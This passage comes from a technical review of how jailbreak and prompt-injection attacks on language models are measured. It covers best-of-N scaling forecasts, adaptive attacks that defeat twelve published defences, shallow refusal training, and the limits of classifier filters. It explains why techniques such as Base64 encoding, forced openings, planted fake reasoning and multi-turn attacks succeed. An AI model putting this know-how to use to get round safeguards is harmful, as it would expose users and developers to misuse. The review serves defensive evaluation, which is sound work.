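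The exponent b therefore depends on the model, the attack, the judge and the list of goals. Adding a batch of very hard goals will flatten the curve even if the model stays the same.

### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Running 10,000 tries on every goal is expensive, so several teams have tried to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 tries and extended it to the end of each run, at 7,200 or 10,000 tries. Across text, image and audio attacks, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They tended to be too low where the final rate was high.

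The obvious method, putting each goal's observed success rate into the repeated-tries formula, fails badly with only 100 tries per goal. A goal with a true success rate of 0.3% per try will show no successes in 100 tries about 74% of the time. Its estimated success rate is then zero for any number of tries, although 1,000 tries would break it 95% of the time.

Fitting a line to the early part of the curve has problems too. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the points on the curve are not independent, because they all come from the same tries, and that some are much more precise than others. The curve may also start to follow a power law only after more tries than the tester can run. They recommend estimating how the chance of success varies across goals and calculating the curve from that. They model these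 chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of distributions between 0 and 1. They also use more of the available tries on the hardest goals, because those determine the success rate when the number of tries is large.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same distribution and reduce the forecast to one line:

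ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The tester measures the success rate after n tries and uses the number of successes on each goal to estimate α, which corresponds to b. If attacks succeed on 60% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast rate for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

Feng and colleagues forecast the attack success rate at 1,000 tries from the results of 100 tries, using three attacks, two models and two judges. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that plugs in observed rates. In one case, where the attack made random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, their method predicted a rate of 89.4% and the plug-in method predicted 77.2%. The actual rate was 92.6%.

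The same experiments show that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack program called ADV-LLM beat random text changes when each had one try. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 tries their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM under the same judge. A test suite that selects attacks by their success on one try could therefore discard the one that works better over many tries.

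The most recent work, Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026), argues that the curve has no fixed exponent. It claims that very hard goals are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent keeps growing with the number of tries. In Biroli's measurements on a small Qwen model, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. If he is right, a power law fitted to early tries will underestimate the final success rate, which would be consistent with the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues got for their most vulnerable models.

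Biroli's forecasts for 10,000 tries were off by a factor of about 1.2 in the share of requests that had not yet been broken. A forecast using Feng's approach was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. Biroli's result is a good test of the theory, but the method wouldn't save a tester any work here, because the forecasting model was fitted to 30,000 answers per request (300 for each of 100 variations), more than the 10,000 it was predicting. The attack also added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which an attacker who can only send prompts cannot do, although a check with ordinary character changes showed the same structure. In a human audit, only 14% of the responses that the main judge had flagged on one model were harmful. The forecasts held up under a stricter judge, so the way the success rate changes with more tries seems more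 trustworthy than the rate itself.

A developer may instead want to know how bad the worst prompt will be once a model has received far more prompts than anyone tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of a sample of prompts would draw out dangerous chemical or biological information, then extrapolated from the ten most effective. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or not for years. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach, using risk estimates on 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to model the risk on the other 70%.

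All these forecasts assume that the attacker keeps generating attempts in the same way. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that learn from the model's earlier replies, and Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who do not adapt. Researchers can use 100 tries to forecast what 10,000 tries of the same attack would achieve, but not what would happen if the attacker devised a better one.

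### Attacks built for the defence

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive one is designed or tuned against the defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that most papers proposing a defence use static tests, either replaying a stored list of old jailbreaks or running a general attack program without adjusting it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each of twelve published defences with the method they thought most likely to beat it. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

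All the methods worked by trial and error. An attacker, usually a language model, proposed a text, saw how the defended system responded, and revised it. Some attacks ran for up to 800 queries per case, and others trained the attacking model on its own results. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because the attacking model sometimes got a high score without breaking the defence.

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds a passage that a program has tuned to prevent harmful answers. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 95% of the time or more against each. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on a static benchmark, but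 the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against the other two.

Four of the defences are filters. Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor let through at least 90% of adaptive attacks when they guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PIGuard let through 71%. The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test phrase to repeat and treats a failure as a sign of tampering, but attackers still made the model do their task instead of the user's, with more than 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent when they knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time once they knew how it worked.

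The clearest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent comes across planted instructions. On 80 cases, Nasr and colleagues ran both the benchmark's own fixed attack and their adaptive search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
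| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static test gave a 0% attack success rate with every defence and with no defence. A researcher who used only that test, and only on a defended model, could have credited the defence with perfect security.

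The adaptive columns also show that some defences helped. Spotlighting lowered the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it on both models, though it also made the agents much worse at their ordinary work. Several defences also made attacks take more queries. The search needed a median of 13 queries to break undefended Gemini and 46 with PIGuard. For GPT-5 Mini, the median rose from 58 queries to 110 with MELON. These medians leave out the cases where the search failed, so they understate the extra work. Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve defences is robust, which is right if robust means that a determined attacker fails, but some of them did increase the effort an attack required.

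People did better than the programs. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attacked. The automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed, though. Against MELON, the success rate per submission was between 0% and 2.4%, depending on the model. A report could therefore give the contest's success rate as about 1% or 100%, depending on whether it counts submissions or scenarios.

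Success rates per submission were also unreliable. With PromptGuard on, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% with it off. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably arose because different people attempted the two versions, or because the same people had more practice at one of them.

The team left out one group of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material. Planted text then can't change which actions the agent takes, so the attack would fail in most of the test scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means the twelve results can't be generalised to every possible defence against prompt injection.

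Researchers had already met this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and variations on known attacks kept defeating defences published at leading conferences. A single paper in 2017 bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. Training gave real protection only when the trainers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against the kind of attack they used. For image classifiers, a standard program that needs little computing power finds attacks better than any person can, so surviving it is evidence that a defence works. Language models are harder to test because no program of that quality exists for them, and a defence that survives an automated attack may still fail against a skilled person.

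US government testers had seen both kinds of effort raise the rate some months earlier. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 when the centre was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, describes prompt injection tests on agents. New attacks developed for the tests succeeded much more often than the benchmark's existing ones. Repeated tries raised the average success rate further, from 57% on one try to 80% over several, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every task had had the same 57% chance, three tries would have raised the rate to 92%, so some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others.

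Adaptive attacks also work against the strongest commercial safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The objection that real attackers are weaker

Developers can fairly object that hardly anyone who attacks their products resembles these testers. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. When they attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a commercial service would normally hide. A real attacker also pays for queries and may lose the account long before the 800th query. On this view, a 90% success rate under ideal conditions exaggerates the danger.

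Nasr and colleagues assume, as cryptographers have since the nineteenth century, that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample resources. Designs leak, and a defence that depends on a secret design can fail all at once. Cryptographers do accept defences that could be broken in principle, but only if breaking them would take more computation than any existing technology can provide. A day on a cluster of rented processors is far below that threshold.

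The contestants did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, and they still won in every scenario. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Someone who plants text on a web page cannot watch a stranger's agent this way, but can often sign up for the same product and practise on it. The median successful search took only between 13 and 110 queries. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it without needing the same skill.

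The objection is still right that a 90% rate from adaptive attacks does not estimate how many real attacks succeed, because most real attackers are less capable and some of them get caught. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. To estimate the harm a product will do this year, a tester should use attackers like those the product faces, with realistic budgets.

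To support a claim that a defence works, though, the tester needs a strong attacker. If experts who know the design fail, weaker attackers will probably fail too, but testers can infer very little about experts from weak attackers' failures. Even a failed expert attack is limited evidence. A test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried.

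### What a rate has to state

Testers should therefore report the effort behind an attack success rate, starting with the number of tries allowed per goal. They should give the rate for more than one number of tries. Rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries would distinguish a system with a few weak spots from one that is slightly weak everywhere, as in the table of invented systems above. Testers should also say what changed between tries and whether the attack stopped at its first success. Promptfoo suggests adding the median and 95th-percentile number of tries to success, because two attacks with the same final rate can differ greatly in how quickly they succeed.

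Compute should be reported separately from the number of tries, which can leave out most of the attacker's work. For example, GCG can appear in a results table as one try per goal, but according to Nasr and colleagues, it uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find one short string. If the attacker ran those queries on a copy of another model, the target's developer would never have seen them. Reporting the cost in money also lets readers compare an attack that sends many cheap queries with one that sends a few expensive ones.

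Expert hours matter because people still find attacks that programs miss. Trajectory Labs, for example, reported both the hours it spent on Fable 5.1 and the requests it made. Hours are a rough measure of effort, since the best contestant in Nasr's study was far more effective than a typical one. Testers should therefore also describe the attackers' experience. Evaluators who record expert hours for successive models can see whether models are becoming harder to break.

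Finally, the tester should state what the attackers knew about the defence, including whether they knew a filter was present, and what feedback they got, such as the filter's score after every try. Knowing how MELON worked raised the attackers' success rate by 19 percentage points.

In an invented example of a complete statement, two experienced testers who had read the design documents spent 40 hours each and $3,000 on queries, and saw only the system's final answers. Their best attack succeeded on 2% of goals on the first try, 9% within ten tries and 11% within 100. A developer could conclude from these figures, but not from the 2% alone, that further tries help an attacker little after the first ten, and that the next step is to examine the few goals on which the attack succeeded.

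## The limits of refusal training

A jailbreak has to get past the model's own tendency to refuse, whatever other safeguards are in place. The way developers train this tendency explains many of the gaps that attackers find.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only learned to continue text will answer most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 such requests to two versions of Llama 2 7B. The base version, which had no safety training, produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version produced none.

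Developers usually begin by pairing harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with useful answers. They then adjust the model's weights to make those replies more likely. Next, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring model is trained on choices that people or another AI model made between pairs of answers.

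This second stage does not optimise for the score alone. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe the objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. In outline, training maximises:

reward − β × (change from the earlier model) + γ × (accuracy at predicting ordinary text)

The last two terms, weighted by β and γ, stop the model from losing its general abilities. They also make training trade safety off against the behaviour of a model that would have answered.

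In both stages, the model has to infer the developer's rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and has a model use it to reason about a request. OpenAI then discards poor results, removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided. A final round of reward training uses a scoring model that can read the policy.

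### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why refusals fail. One is competing objectives. A model is trained to follow instructions and write plausible text, but also to refuse harmful requests, and the attack brings these objectives into conflict. For example, a user tells the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, but a refusal is unlikely to follow that opening.

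The other is mismatched generalisation, where an attack uses an ability the model gained in general training that safety training did not cover. Large models learn Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, from the internet, but their safety training probably contained no harmful requests written in it.

The team tested these ideas on 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, and counted any on-topic answer as a success. They compared some attacks with near-copies that lacked the feature thought to make them work. On GPT-4, demanding an agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of requests (seven), while demanding the opening "Hello!" succeeded on 6% (two), a difference that could be chance. Forbidding the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25%, while reversing those rules succeeded on none, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

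| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64 attacks only because it usually couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, so its greater ability made it vulnerable. Attacks that combined several simple tricks had the highest success rates, at 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3.

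All these models are long out of date. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as poorly understood, but developers have since closed many of the specific gaps. The six fixed disguises in Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* include Base64, split-up words, role play and encyclopedia-style framing. Versions of each had worked on at least a third of the requests to GPT-4 in 2023. Taken together, the six now almost always fail against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The requests and judges differ between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

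Framing has been harder to defend against, and it fits the competing-objectives account best. Among prompts that got a reply, Franco's one-shot persuasion attack succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, its success rate against Fable 5.1 was 45.6%. The attacking model also changed between the two rounds, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result does not support the idea that trained resistance to persuasion automatically carries over to the next version.

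### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness. Safety training could achieve nearly all of its visible effect by changing only the first few words of a response. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team forced the base version to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

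The reason is that a model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The second factor may stay high, and then an attacker who obtains the first few tokens can probably get the rest. To check whether this happens, the team compared the two versions' next-token probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

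Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop partway through a harmful reply. People who write example replies do not start with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reward training, a model that always opens with a refusal never receives a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples by taking 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cutting many of the answers off at a random point in the first 100 tokens, and continuing with a refusal. They trained the Llama 2 chat model further on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests to keep it useful.

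| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer forced to begin with 5 to 40 harmful tokens | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, on the team's 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied randomness settings, on the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new examples resembled only the attack in the first row, so some of the gain carried over to attacks absent from training. But according to the team, all of these attacks work by getting past the opening words, so the result is weak evidence about role play or translation. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the test does not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

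*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, although it cites the 2024 work for this claim. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request, a decision and then the answer. This spreads the effect of training across the assessment, so an attacker has no single opening phrase to displace.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal training is shallow. The researchers interrupted answers partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal state at that point. A simple detector could separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and it did so better as the answers got longer. The model therefore still carries a clear signal of harm deep into a harmful answer, but that signal's effect on the output is shallow.

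### Training against known attacks

Developers can strengthen refusals through adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data, paired with the refusals the model should have given. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. But the model also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role play, and attacks from other families still worked. Similarly, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG gained much less resistance to PAIR than to GCG.

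Training against prompt injection has had mixed results too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. One was SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to ignore planted instructions. The open-weight models, including SecAlign, were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models.

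Another approach trains the model's internal representations. Circuit Breakers, a method from 2024, disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. In principle, this should work against any attack, including new ones. But the attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed against it succeeded every time.

### Reasoning about policy and judging the answer

Teaching a model to reason about a written policy seems to generalise better. OpenAI reported that o1, its first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. In one published example, a user wrote a request in a simple letter cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the message in its reasoning, identified the attempt to get around the policy, and refused. Such reasoning directly addresses mismatched generalisation,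 because the model turns an unfamiliar input into a plain one before deciding whether to comply.

The decision to refuse can still be unstable. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models on policy reasoning written by seven other models. Some harmful requests still got unsafe answers, often after sensible-looking reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had received unsafe answers got a safe one more than half the time. An attacker who can resend the request can still keep trying until an unsafe answer appears.

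The unsafe answers also stayed closer to what each model would have written before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose the safest-looking of the eight answers, which reduced the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Their table shows drops of 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general-knowledge test, though they describe the loss of usefulness as minimal. A 14-billion-parameter model lost about half of its general performance after learning from a teacher with only 1.5 billion parameters. Frontier developers can use much stronger teachers, so their models probably lose less.

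Policy reasoning also leaves a problem with intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. The team's solution, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, makes the safety of the answer the main consideration:

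reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A fully harmful answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a flat refusal gets little. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details can get a high reward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research towards such answers.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, kept them about as safe when it was plainly malicious, and made safe answers more helpful in both cases. Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many other ways.

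The main test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, so it measures how the model handles ambiguous requests better than how it resists determined attackers. The reward also scores one response at a time, so an attacker who splits up a task may get a series of answers that each deserve a high score.

### Whether more capable models refuse better

A model's capability seems to be only weakly related to its robustness against jailbreaks. In his talk, Davies compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and reported an R² of 0.097. GPQA scores therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

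His data came from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, apparently the one described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Two models of similar capability, o3-mini and o4-mini, differed substantially in robustness.

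Newer data look much the same. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success rates. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (*INFUSE*, 2026) tested 19 models on long command-line tasks with planted instructions and found a correlation of −0.28 between attack success rates and scores on a different capability test.

These correlations are imprecise. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.31 runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so in that contest alone, the effect of capability could be anything from strongly protective to slightly harmful. Comparisons across companies also mix capability with differences in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but attackers succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 1.0% and then 0.5%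 for the largest. Capability may therefore help when training is similar, but three models are too few to establish that.

Extra reasoning has not consistently improved robustness either. It helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made little difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their contest, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

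Most of this evidence concerns agents and prompt injection, and may not apply to harmful requests in chat. In the *INFUSE* tests, no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so models that resisted an injection rarely did so by refusing. Franco's jailbreak results show no steady improvement between versions, since the newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 under both tree search and persuasion.

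Davies attributes the largest improvements to companies' targeted investment. His team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack, but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Such investment can include separate classifiers as well as further training, so the 40-fold increase in time doesn't show how much refusal training contributed.

### The same model reads the request and decides

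Refusal training handles ordinary misuse well. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered only 3% of Wei and colleagues' harmful requests, and Claude v1.3 answered none. Refusal training also adds little compute when the model is in use, since the model writes a short refusal instead of an answer. The model can use the whole conversation and all its abilities to work out what the user wants. A weaker filter might not have been able to read the cipher that o1 decoded.

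The same model both interprets a disguised request and decides whether to answer it, and the attacker has written much of the text it bases that decision on. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the most successful strategy was to plant fake model reasoning in which the harmful action was already approved. This worked in only 4.3% of attempts, and most of the models had reasoning switched off, so its effect on reasoning models is uncertain. But it targets the reasoning step that policy-reasoning training relies on.

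Failing to refuse a harmful request also becomes more dangerous as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers measured how much worse Claude models performed on benchmarks when jailbroken. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. A strong model can often decode a request hidden in a complicated disguise and still answer it competently, whereas a weak one may misread the request or answer it badly.

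Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A separate check can judge a request without being trained to carry it out, but only if it is capable enough to understand the request.

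## The limits of input and output filters

A developer can update an input or output filter without retraining the model, so updating a filter is usually the quickest response to a new jailbreak. But a filter has to run on every message, which limits how large and slow it can be, and a small, fast filter is often less able to interpret a message than the model it protects.

### What each kind of filter reads

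The simplest filters are word rules, which block any text that matches a list of phrases or patterns. They take almost no computation to run, but they block history essays that mention bombs and miss harmful requests that avoid the listed words. They work best against text with a fixed form. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find system commands and invisible characters in planted instructions.

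A small classifier can learn from labelled examples which words tend to appear in attacks. Rao and colleagues built one that counts the words in a prompt, gives rare words more weight, and adds up the evidence. On more than 2,000 test prompts, it blocked 96.5% of attacks and 13% of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma, a filter based on a small language model, blocked only 4.6% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless prompts. The comparison favours the word-counting classifier, which had trained on about 28,000 prompts from the same collections as the test. Like the detectors that Fomin studied, it might do much worse on unfamiliar data. It also discards everything except words made of letters, so it would miss a request encoded as numbers.

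Larger classifiers are language models that developers have trained further on labelled text. Some, such as Meta's Llama Guard, look for harmful subjects, while others, such as InjecGuard, look for signs of an attack. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a request as a programming task. InjecGuard flagged all of the prompts aimed at GPT-4o, and Llama Guard flagged 39%. On plain harmful requests, InjecGuard flagged 47% and Llama Guard 96%.

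A developer can also give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask it whether a text breaks the rules. Such a model interprets text better than a small classifier, and the developer can change the policy by editing the instructions. But it is slower and more expensive, and an attacker can try to manipulate it through the text it judges.

All these filters examine only text. A probe instead examines the main model's internal activity while it processes the text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external filters miss the most informative evidence, because planted instructions take effect inside the model before any output reaches a filter. If the model has decoded a cipher, its internal state may also contain the decoded meaning. A probe adds little computation because the model has already done most of what is needed, but only someone with access to the model's internals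 can use one.

Filters that read a model's internals can still miss jailbreaks. GradSafe, another filter in the study by Xin and colleagues, calculates how a language model's weights would have to change for it to comply with the prompt, and checks for a pattern typical of jailbreaks. It flagged none of the CodeChameleon prompts.

### What an answer can reveal

An output filter can check the model's answer, which an input filter has to predict from the prompt. When Xin and colleagues used CodeChameleon on GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the answers. The prompts hid the requests in code, but the model had to decode them to answer, and it usually answered in plain language.

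The output filter still missed some successful attacks. A judge model counted 71% of the answers as successful attacks, so at least 12% of the requests produced a harmful answer that the filter did not flag. With the multi-message attack Crescendo, the judge counted 43% of the attacks as successful but the filter flagged only 10% of the answers, so it missed at least three-quarters of the successful attacks. An answer can look like ordinary chemistry or history without the conversation that shows what the user was trying to do, so it helps to give an output filter that conversation as well. Attackers can also ask for the answer in code, as Adversa did on Gemini.

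### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a message. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The number of each depends on how common harmful requests are.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also blocks about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests. The share of flags that are correct is:

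99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

About one flag in a hundred is therefore a true positive, even though the filter classifies more than 99.8% of requests correctly. A single flag is very weak evidence against a user, so a company that closed accounts after one flag would mostly punish innocent people.

Now suppose a lower threshold would catch 99.9% of harmful requests but block 1% of harmless ones. Of the ten million requests, the filter would stop roughly one more harmful one and block about 90,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the harmful request could help someone spread a dangerous pathogen, but probably not if it would produce an insulting poem.

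The 99% in this example is also optimistic for a filter under attack. Anthropic reports that a new Fable 5 classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but it trained the classifier specifically to block that technique. An attacker who rewords a request until it passes will succeed more often than the 1% miss rate, because each new wording is another chance to get through.

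Cost limits how many requests a filter can check. Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a filter and paid just under one cent per sample. At that price, checking all ten million requests would cost about $96,000, compared with about $97 for only the 10,099 that the first filter flagged. This second check could correct many of the first filter's mistakes, and Anthropic's two-stage check on Fable 5.1 follows the same logic. However, the second filter never checks the harmful requests that the first one missed.

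### Choosing more false positives

Anthropic published diagrams that show how it places this threshold. Requests range from plainly benign to plainly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between, and the classifier blocks every request on the harmful side of a line. If the classifier made no mistakes, that line could sit where the ambiguous requests begin. Anthropic sets it closer to the benign end to create a safety margin, which it made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

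The margin also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks that make a request look slightly safer than it is, since an attacker who gets slightly past the line reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. It doesn't help when a jailbreak makes a plainly harmful request look plainly benign.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the dual-use problem with the blood-pressure drug captopril, whose developers first isolated toxic components of snake venom. The company knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Blocked users get an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal, which makes each false positive less disruptive.

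In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's second diagram shows the line moving towards the harmful end, and the company attributes the change to a better classifier. Anthropic reports that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how many such requests the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change reduced protection, or by how much.

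### Published jailbreaks against six filters

Many jailbreak papers test a model without filters, which may exaggerate how well the attacks would work on a real product. To check this, Xin and colleagues combined five existing benchmarks into 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. In all, they ran ten attacks across seven models and passed the prompts and answers through six filters.

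The table shows the eight attacks with results on GPT-4o. The pass rate is the share of attempts in which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. GradSafe checked only prompts.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Pass rate, by attack | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 23–50% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 3–48% | 0.03 |
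| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0–63% | 0.03 |
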